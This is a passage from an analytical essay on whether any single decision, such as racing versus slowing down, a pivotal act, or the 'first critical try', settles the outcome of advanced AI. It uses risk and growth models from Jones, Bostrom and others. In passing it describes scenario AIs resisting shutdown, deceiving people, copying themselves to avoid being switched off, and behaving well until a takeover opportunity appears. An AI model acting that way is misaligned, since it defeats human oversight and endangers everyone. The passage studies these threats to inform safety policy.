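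The committee's vote to race is less decisive than its place in the story suggests. China later offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and the American president turns it down. The narrator calls December 2027 "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. By that reckoning, people still had about two months after the vote to change course, and at least one obvious opportunity to do so, the proposed treaty.

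In *AI 2027*, a lot still has to go right after the vote to slow down. Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world, but none of them tries. The president chooses to try to beat China instead of making a deal, and no war follows. In April 2028 the safety researchers have a single chance to make the superintelligence safe, and some beg for more time but don't get it. The scenario's summary says that the committee "thankfully" uses its power in ways that are largely good for the world.

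Kokotajlo and his colleagues make only limited claims about the vote. The introduction to *AI 2027* says that their aim is accurate prediction and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible. They then returned to the same branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The two endings therefore don't have equal standing as predictions, and the fork is partly a product of how the team wrote the story. They think slowing down is the better choice at the fork, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in either ending. They also compare predicting the strategy of superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

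Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the slowdown ending is a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. He would rather have international agreements, with equipment that lets each country check what the other's chips are doing, and a democratic process for choosing the AI's values. He gives humanity a 25 to 30 percent chance of achieving that.

The committee's vote matters so much because OpenBrain has no close American rival. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), it has two, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. If OpenBrain stopped for two months in that position while the others carried on, it would drop to third place. The race would continue even if its committee voted 10–0 to slow down.

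The AI industry of 2026 looks more like the later scenario. Even people near the top of the leading companies don't think the choice to slow down is theirs to make. According to Fortune (2026), experts say no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders asking governments and one another for restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are.

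Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries move slowly towards superintelligence. The work would take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. Signing the agreement would be a momentous decision, and so would deciding each year to keep to it.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

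Another candidate is the decision to carry out a pivotal act, which comes up only after somebody has built a powerful AI. A pivotal act is one large action by one actor that moves the world from a dangerous course to a safe one. When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated alignment online in 2021, Yudkowsky used the term for something the first developers of AGI would do with it that would keep later systems from destroying the world.

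Yudkowsky reasoned that even if everything else went well, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups had AGI. Those groups might agree not to make it dangerously powerful, but after that too many people would have the technology, and sooner or later one of them would make it too powerful. Somebody would therefore have to act before the period ended to prevent every later dangerous system. He knew of no way to do this without advanced AI, since otherwise people could simply do it. So he concluded that the first group to get AGI must use it to prevent those later systems, choosing the least dangerous task that would be enough.

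A made-up example shows why the number of groups matters. Suppose each group with the technology has an independent 1 percent chance per year of launching a system that kills everyone. With five groups, the world has about a 95 percent chance of surviving a year. With a hundred groups, the chance is about 37 percent for one year and 13 percent for two. If every group were modestly more cautious, that would only delay the catastrophe. The calculation assumes that nobody can stop a dangerous system after its launch. LeCun denies this, saying that people's own AI will protect them.

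Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which the AI would make faster progress on alignment than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than it sounded, because an AI that did alignment research would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and it would need those same abilities to deceive people or escape. Ngo thought an AI could be much better than people at understanding things without being much inclined to pursue goals in the world. If he's right, the first developers might get a great deal of help from the AI without taking drastic action against anyone.

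In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity needs to change course substantially and that anything powerful enough to stop all later dangerous systems is itself dangerous. But he took that danger as a reason why no single company should attempt it.

Critch, also an AI researcher, thinks the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. If a laboratory plans to shut down everyone else's projects by force, its rivals will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. (De Garis's Terrans and Cosmists similarly arm because each side expects the other to strike.) The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to break property laws and violate national borders for the greater good. Its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them would steal a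 copy of the AI and use it against the company.

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many actors bring about a change of the same size in many steps. His example is a worldwide security system that detects rogue AI and switches off the equipment it runs on. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. Critch thinks the process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody would have to fear that one group was about to seize control.

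Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's example sounded "less scary" only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to allow it. He had chosen a frightening example himself in order to be frank. Nobody could tell whether Critch had a less frightening proposal, he wrote, until Critch made a more definite one.

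This is a good reply to Critch's example. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it was in the United States and thought it had found a rogue AI in China or Russia. If it would attack, sharing its construction among several countries doesn't make it much less aggressive. But Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address the objection about racing, which concerns what rivals do when they learn of the plan. He had also been vague himself about which act he meant. In 2021 he told Ngo that his usual example stood in for the one he had in mind, which he didn't name. He said that it too was far outside what politicians would consider acceptable, but that it would be easier to align an AI to carry it out.

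Critch conceded that a pivotal process would involve many coordination problems and that humanity might not solve them. He claimed only that trying it was safer and more practical than relying on one institution. His main fear is that a single actor will cause the disaster while trying to prevent it, whereas Yudkowsky's is that many actors won't do enough in time. They may both be right, in which case neither plan would work.

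### Too many decisive decisions

| Decision | Who would make it | When | Why people think it would be final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the most dangerous technologies or give them up | Humanity as a whole | Before the knowledge spreads | Nobody can take back an idea |
| Ban superintelligence or allow it | Governments | Before anyone builds it | There is no second try |
| Build godlike machines or forbid them | Whichever side wins a war | Late this century | The machines become too strong to fight |
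| Which aims to give the first superintelligence | Its developers, or whoever controls them | During training | The machine will protect its aims |
| Race on or slow down | A committee at the leading company | When warning signs appear | The AI soon escapes human control |
| Use the first AGI to stop all later ones, or not | The first developers | Within months or a few years of building it | Otherwise someone eventually builds a lethal system |

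Jared Kaplan of Anthropic adds the decision about whether to let AI train itself. At most one of these decisions can affect the outcome more than any other, so most of the people who claim this about the decision they name must be wrong.

Accounts that name different decisions could all be partly right if each decision is necessary for a good outcome and none is sufficient. Suppose a good outcome depends on four decisions all going right, and each independently has a 70 percent chance. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Making any one of the four certain to go right would raise it to about 34 percent. People campaigning over any one of these decisions could truthfully say that getting it wrong would rule out a good outcome, but getting it right would still leave the outcome dependent on the other three.

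One decision would stand out if the others were likely to go well anyway. If three of the four each have a 90 percent chance of going well and the fourth has a 10 percent chance, the chance of a good outcome is about 7 percent. Making the fourth certain to go well raises it to 73 percent, while making one of the others certain raises it only to 8 percent. Showing that one decision settles the outcome therefore requires showing that the others are likely to go well, as well as that a mistake in that one would be fatal. Yudkowsky's pivotal act would not have passed this test in 2021, because it needed a powerful AI that did what its makers intended, and he thought that was extremely difficult too.

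## What would have to be true for one decision to settle the outcome?

For one choice to do most to settle the outcome, five things have to be true of it.

1. It is a distinct event. Somebody could say, at least afterwards, when it happened and what the options were. If it is really thousands of small choices about budgets and training runs, none of them settles much, and anyone who wants a different result has to change how a whole industry behaves.
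2. Someone is able to make it. Some person or group could take either option and make it hold. A company that stops work on a system its rival will finish next month has made a choice, but it has hardly changed what the world gets.
3. The outcome depends strongly on it. A good ending is much more likely with one option than with the other. A dramatic and permanent decision can still fail here, if the odds are about the same either way.
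4. Nobody can undo it. Otherwise the later decisions about whether to keep to it matter as well.
5. The chooser can tell which option is which. Someone who has to open one of two unmarked doors does settle what happens next, but only as a coin would, and there is no point in urging them to choose wisely.

These conditions are hard to meet together because each is easiest to meet at a different time. People will know most about a superintelligence shortly before it arrives, but by then many companies may be able to build one. Stopping would have been easier when only a few researchers were trying, but nobody then could have said exactly what they should stop.

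It is also doubtful that there will be a distinct event. Researchers at METR (2026) found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI's abilities to its further improvement. Others reserve the term for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by Dean Ball of OpenAI, points out that people have long used AI to improve AI. So a government that wanted to forbid companies from starting recursive self-improvement would first have to define what counts as starting it.

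Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees that self-improvement won't begin at a precise moment, but still thinks it useful to speak of a point of no return, after which human decisions can't in practice change the result. There may well be such a point, but passing it isn't a decision, just as a driver whose brakes are failing on a hill doesn't choose when it becomes too late to stop.

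### Ten steps, with and without repairs

Suppose that a good outcome takes ten steps, and that each independently goes right with probability 0.95. If all ten must go right, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A bad decision that lowers the probability for one step to 0.5 nearly halves the chance of success, to 0.95⁹ × 0.5, or about 0.32.

If people can instead repair any three errors, they fail only when four or more steps go wrong, and their chance of success is 0.999. If one step's chance of going right drops to 0.5, the overall chance of success falls only to 0.995.

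The stakes are the same in both versions, and could be as high as anyone likes. High stakes are a reason to be careful with all ten steps, but they don't make one of them decisive. (They do make small changes worth caring about. The coin toss in the forgiving version still raises the chance of failure more than fourfold, which matters if failure means extinction.)

The forgiving version depends on repairs always working. If an error at one step would stop people from repairing anything afterwards, they have to get that step right, even if they could easily fix errors at the other nine. A choice would therefore be decisive if getting it wrong left people unable to correct their errors.

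### The first critical try

Running a misaligned superintelligence is the usual candidate for such a mistake. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system so powerful that failure would be fatal. When a bridge falls down, engineers can study the wreckage and build better bridges, but nobody would survive this failure to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument again in their 2025 book, where they compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe for years on the ground, but they can't reach it to make repairs after launch.

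Christiano accepted that there would be a first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky gave too little weight to the tries before it. For example, AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, and people who catch them will have a chance to change their own methods. He also complained that the AI in Yudkowsky's stories is usually far cleverer than it needs to be. The first system able to take over would only barely be able to do so, and by then people might have well-behaved systems of nearly the same ability to help them. Some reviewers of the 2025 book similarly objected that weaker systems will fail first and that people will learn from those failures.

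Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to take over differs in the most important respect from every system tested before it. A weak AI may behave well because it has no better option. Similarly, a cashier's ten years of honesty with small sums is good evidence of how she handles small sums, but much weaker evidence of what she would do if she found the vault open and the cameras off. Researchers can stage an opportunity for an AI to take over, but this test works only as long as the AI can't tell that the opportunity is staged.

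Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the gap in capability between the last system people tested and the first one that could take over. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the one before, the last test closely resembles the real case, but if there is a large jump, the tests would have been done on a different kind of machine. The speed of progress matters too, since people need time to understand one failure before they build the next system.

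Christiano has recently become much more worried about this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will fall. The magazine notes that such short timescales are unusual even among people who fear extinction. According to thezvi, he wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. This is consistent with his old view, because a pause helps only if people can use the time to learn.

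Even if Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, only failure would settle the outcome, because after a success the next company's system would be another critical try. Success would settle it only if it also prevented further critical tries, which is what Yudkowsky wanted a pivotal act to do.

### Checkpoints for intervention

People who doubt that any one moment is decisive often say that a great deal would have to go wrong first. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reasoning from popular books and the press. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave perhaps the shortest version, which is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them.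 In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (He later came to think that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

In the reconstructed argument, a superintelligence can threaten humanity only if people build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. People could intervene at any of these steps, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

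This reverses the ten-step example, because people now need only one checkpoint to work. Suppose each of the five checkpoints has an independent 30 percent chance of stopping the danger. The danger gets past all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If one checkpoint were useless, that probability would rise only to 24 percent, so no single checkpoint would be decisive.

But Swoboda and colleagues think that four of the five opportunities to avoid disaster are nearly useless, because they come after the superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and hack into weapons systems. It would also expect people to try to switch it off, and could copy itself elsewhere first. If they are right, only the decision whether to build it would matter much, and the probability of disaster would be 70 percent on the same figures. The argument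 that humanity has many opportunities would then be close to the claim that one decision settles the outcome.

That conclusion depends on the machine being a full superintelligence, far better than people at persuasion and planning as well as programming. An AI that was brilliant at programming but couldn't keep a power station running would still need people, who might be able to stop it. Some of the checkpoints could also come earlier than the paper assumes. For example, a country can decide to keep AI away from its weapons long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

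The choice of whether to build it may be hard to get right too. Swoboda and colleagues point out that people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. New models have often had abilities that surprised their developers, and tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter asked for in March 2023. Swoboda and colleagues infer that laboratories are unlikely to behave better when the stakes are highest. This may be too gloomy, since people sometimes cooperate more once a danger is obvious, but companies would also be giving up far more money than in 2023.

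### How quickly improvement would speed up

How much anyone can learn or decide between one AI system and the next depends on how fast AI improves once it does the research itself. That speed depends largely on *r*, the number of times software ability doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. "Ability" here means how much research the AI can do on a given set of chips, so doubling it is like having twice as many AI researchers.

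Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research. To double ability again, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But the AI now gets through research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, that is 0.89, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, it is 1.35, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work and getting better at it.

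| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 7 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 20 months |

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI should either fizzle out or blow up, because only a very exact rate of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. Under the formula, his argument holds in the very long run, since progress speeds up forever if *r* is even slightly above 1 and slows down forever if it is slightly below. But people might lose control after only ten doublings, which would make the AI about a thousand times as productive. The time those doublings take does not change abruptly at *r* = 1. It is seven years for a value of *r* below 1 and three years for a value above it, and governments could make many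 decisions in either period.

The starting speed matters at least as much. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take about six months when *r* is 1.2 and about four and a half years when it is 0.7.

The formula also treats improvement as continuous, but people release AI models one at a time. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time taken by each trip round the loop the generation time. He shows that ability can reach infinity at a definite date only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Nobody expects ability to become infinite, but the result matters because Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can shorten every part of the process without limit. If a new generation always takes at least three months, there are at most four a year. Improving by half each time would then multiply ability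 about fivefold a year, which is extremely fast, but somebody could still decide to stop before each new model.

A loop with a minimum generation time isn't necessarily safe. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do, a chance Christiano was relying on. Even without an explosion, a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

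### How strong the loop is now

One way to estimate *r* is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months. *r* would be 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 if research effort had doubled every nine months over the same period, and about 0.67 if it had doubled every four months. The paper measures effort by the number of human researchers and concludes that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1.

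But those researchers also had a growing supply of chips for experiments. If the extra chips produced much of the progress, AI researchers with a fixed supply will do worse than past progress suggests. The report treats this as one of two main obstacles, along with training runs that last for months, but says that more efficient experiments and training might overcome both.

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If "strength" here meant *r*, then *r* would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and each doubling would take at least 16 times as long as the last. Naam's measure may not be the same as *r*, so these figures only illustrate how far his view is from Forethought's. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology,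 and says he could be wrong.

Part of Naam's case is that AI can't yet do the research by itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI reaches an 80 percent success rate only on real research tasks that would take a person no more than about 9 minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmarks give figures 41 and 33 times as large. These limits depend heavily on the success rate required, since OpenAI's agents also finish nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But if each step of a long project fails one time in five, somebody has to keep fixing it. And if people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times faster, however good AI was at the rest.

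In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam also argues that adding more agents in parallel mostly solves problems faster, and does less and less to increase how hard a problem they can solve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more impressed by what persistence can do. The economist Noah Smith recounts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Patel thinks AI research is a lot like mathematics, where AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

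The main evidence on the other side is METR's November report, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times.

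METR's report was the biggest single reason the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026, so the report and the forecasts shouldn't count as independent evidence. Earlier that year, the project had said that its forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that all the forecasters who wrote the November update predicted that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected it around 2030. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz is alarmed too, but he puts the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

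Naam and METR are mostly answering different questions, so they disagree less than it seems. METR measured how fast Anthropic is going, while *r* determines whether that speed will keep rising once AI does the work. A company can double its pace even if its feedback loop would fade once people stopped adding chips and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, think that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. If *r* is 1.2, for example, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much research as the last, but progress still speeds up because the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

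More data may not settle this in time. Ord's paper for Forethought shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited stretch can't confirm or rule out an explosion. Researchers at METR say they are least sure how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So a committee deciding whether to let the loop run might not be able to tell whether the choice is about six months or several decades. It could reasonably stop anyway, because stopping is easier to reverse, but it wouldn't know whether its decision was the most important in history or an expensive but fairly ordinary one.

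### Whether one project could pull far ahead

Even a fast loop might not let one group choose for everyone. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Yudkowsky expected the jump to be local as well as fast, meaning that one AI would leave the rest of the world behind. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes the definition from the book of the debate, in which "fast" means weeks or hours, and the resulting AI can quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Bostrom later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

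Hanson thought that useful ideas spread to other groups, and that groups advance mostly by trading with others. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. The team invented the computer mouse, but other people made most of the money from it.

Faster progress makes a given lead more valuable. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival and both follow the same curve. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 90 times. The rival is three months behind in each case, but at the faster rates that might be enough for it to lose everything.

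The calculation fails if the rival can copy the leader's methods or steal its model. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company redacted so much of METR's report partly to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster. This suggests that Anthropic's lead depends partly on secrets, which supports Hanson. It also suggests that Anthropic can keep some of those secrets for a while, which is enough for Yudkowsky's argument if the jump takes weeks.

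A lead could also come from a new discovery. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that somebody will find a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that a far more powerful kind of AI will then appear suddenly in an unprepared world. It cites the human brain as proof that such a core exists. If the prediction is right, most evidence about today's models is irrelevant. The discoverers would be well placed to make a decisive choice if they realised in time what they had found.

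Even if one project gained a decisive advantage, no single person's decision would necessarily settle the outcome. If the leading project's AI does what the project's leaders want, they could dominate the world, but they could also change their minds later, so their first decision might not be final. If the AI doesn't do what they want, the AI has the advantage, and the last decision that mattered was the one to keep going, which the leaders may have made as a routine matter several months earlier.

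## What do models say when the choice is treated as a gamble?

A society deciding whether to develop powerful AI could treat the decision as a bet, in which it becomes very rich if it wins and extinct if it loses. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) worked out how many years a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer each year but also has a small chance each year of killing everyone.

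### Jones's stopping rule

Let consumption per person grow at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and let δ be the yearly chance of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that anyone is still alive is e^(−δ*T*). For simplicity, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume *c* forever. Society chooses *T* to maximise

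e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

where *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing people get from a year at consumption *c*, on a scale where being dead counts as zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) = δ × *u*(*c*), which rearranges to

*u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* ÷ δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones divides a typical American figure of $250,000 for a year of life by average consumption of about $40,000, which gives roughly 6. Another year of AI raises consumption by *g*, but it also brings a δ chance of losing lives worth six times what people consume. Society should therefore continue using AI while *g* is more than 6δ. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so the risk eventually outweighs the growth.

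Suppose *g* is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent. Then *g* ÷ δ is 10, and society should stop once the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(*c*/*c*₀), which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

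Relative risk aversion measures how fast extra money loses its value, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, wellbeing at consumption *c* is 7 − 1/*c* and a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1. That value reaches 10 when consumption has risen 57 percent, to 11/7. Society stops after about 4.5 years, with a survival chance of about 96 percent.

If δ is 2 percent, *g* ÷ δ is 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so society should stop at once, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both values of δ. Doubling δ cuts the programme from 40 years to zero, and experts' estimates of the overall risk differ by much more than a factor of two.

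People who agree about the danger may still want to stop at different times. With relative risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. That person would want to run the AI even at δ = 2 percent, while the average American would want to switch it off. Jones points out that people in poor countries have more to gain from higher living standards, so they have more reason to take the gamble.

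### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones also considers a one-time gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or makes the economy grow faster from then on. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
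|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When relative risk aversion is 2, infinite wealth is worth only a 7.1 percent risk because wellbeing has an upper limit. It equals 7 − 1/*c*, so it is 6 today and can never pass 7, however rich people become. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, they should accept a risk of up to one in seven, or 14.3 percent, to reach 7. But ordinary growth would take them towards 7 anyway, and with Jones's other assumptions this halves the acceptable risk.

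If relative risk aversion is 1 or less, wellbeing rises without limit as consumption grows, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones reasonably finds this unappealing. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends much more on how people value extra consumption than on how much of it they would get.

Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra wealth does. People can weigh a risk of dying now against a lower risk of dying later. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. The median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. A society that believed this figure and had a relative risk aversion of 2 would refuse the gamble for infinite wealth but accept it for a second century of life.

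Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and relative risk aversion of 2, Jones finds that a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because all the later generations would live longer too.

These results depend partly on Jones treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but most people would probably think extinction is worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk than the table allows.

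### Bostrom's heart patient

Bostrom (2026) also focuses on longer life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He had written for years about the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but this paper counts only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have surgery. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

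Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years to the original 40, *x* would have to be below one in three.

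Bostrom's more useful models let people wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. With 40 years left on average, each person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year of delay. If the launch risk is 50 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying before a launch that would have worked only half the time, a loss of about 1.25 points, so waiting is worthwhile. At a launch risk of 20 percent, another year lowers the risk by 2 points, but the chance of dying first takes away about 2 points, so there is little reason to wait much longer.

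| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

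These waits are based on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Counting future years for less can reverse the result. With a 50 percent risk that research can't reduce, the best choice in the model is to launch at once if people don't discount the future, but never to launch if they discount it by 3 percent a year.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, and to slow down after the easier problems are solved. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries, and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

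### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects to leaving out future generations, whom many living people care about. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble.

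In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit and others similarly argued that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a count of life-years leaves much of this out. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's perspective as the correct one, but that it might be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers often work out what follows from one assumption at a time. He added that people also care about their parents, who have less time to wait.

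One commenter observed that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in staking everything on a slim chance of immortality. A 5 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 expected without the gamble, so under Bostrom's simplest model the gamble is worthwhile even with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. His later models favor more caution, but they still leave out the people who would never be born. Others pointed out that a bad launch might leave people alive in lasting misery, whereas death is the worst outcome in the models.

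Counting future people doesn't necessarily rule out taking risks. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks. This suggests that safer AI could tempt such people to launch earlier, so spreading safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely.

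### Changing the plan

Jones's society chooses *T*, the number of years to run the AI, only once, but in practice people could change it as they learned more. Suppose relative risk aversion is 2 and they plan to run the AI for 4.5 years because they think δ, the annual risk, is 1 percent. After two years they learn that it is 2 percent. They should stop immediately, having taken a total risk of about 4 percent instead of the nearly 9 percent their plan would have involved. If they had instead learned that δ was 0.5 percent, they should have continued to year 11.

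Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by adding safety tests to his model. He argues that once tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, people should use the results to decide when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, at slightly higher risk, because people don't have to keep waiting after good results.

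A launch that kills everyone would end this flexibility, but Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch if companies deploy increasingly capable systems over several years.

A revised plan can also include different work during the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a company that puts all its computing power into safety research for a while and then follows its original development path late. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay, work that would have taken half of it takes only an eighth, and the company can use the rest to make its models safer.

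In Gan's main scenario, such a plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Those figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk and on safety research being productive enough. Nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. Without such research, slowing down may add danger, because people spend longer with models that are already risky and still face the same step up to the next one.

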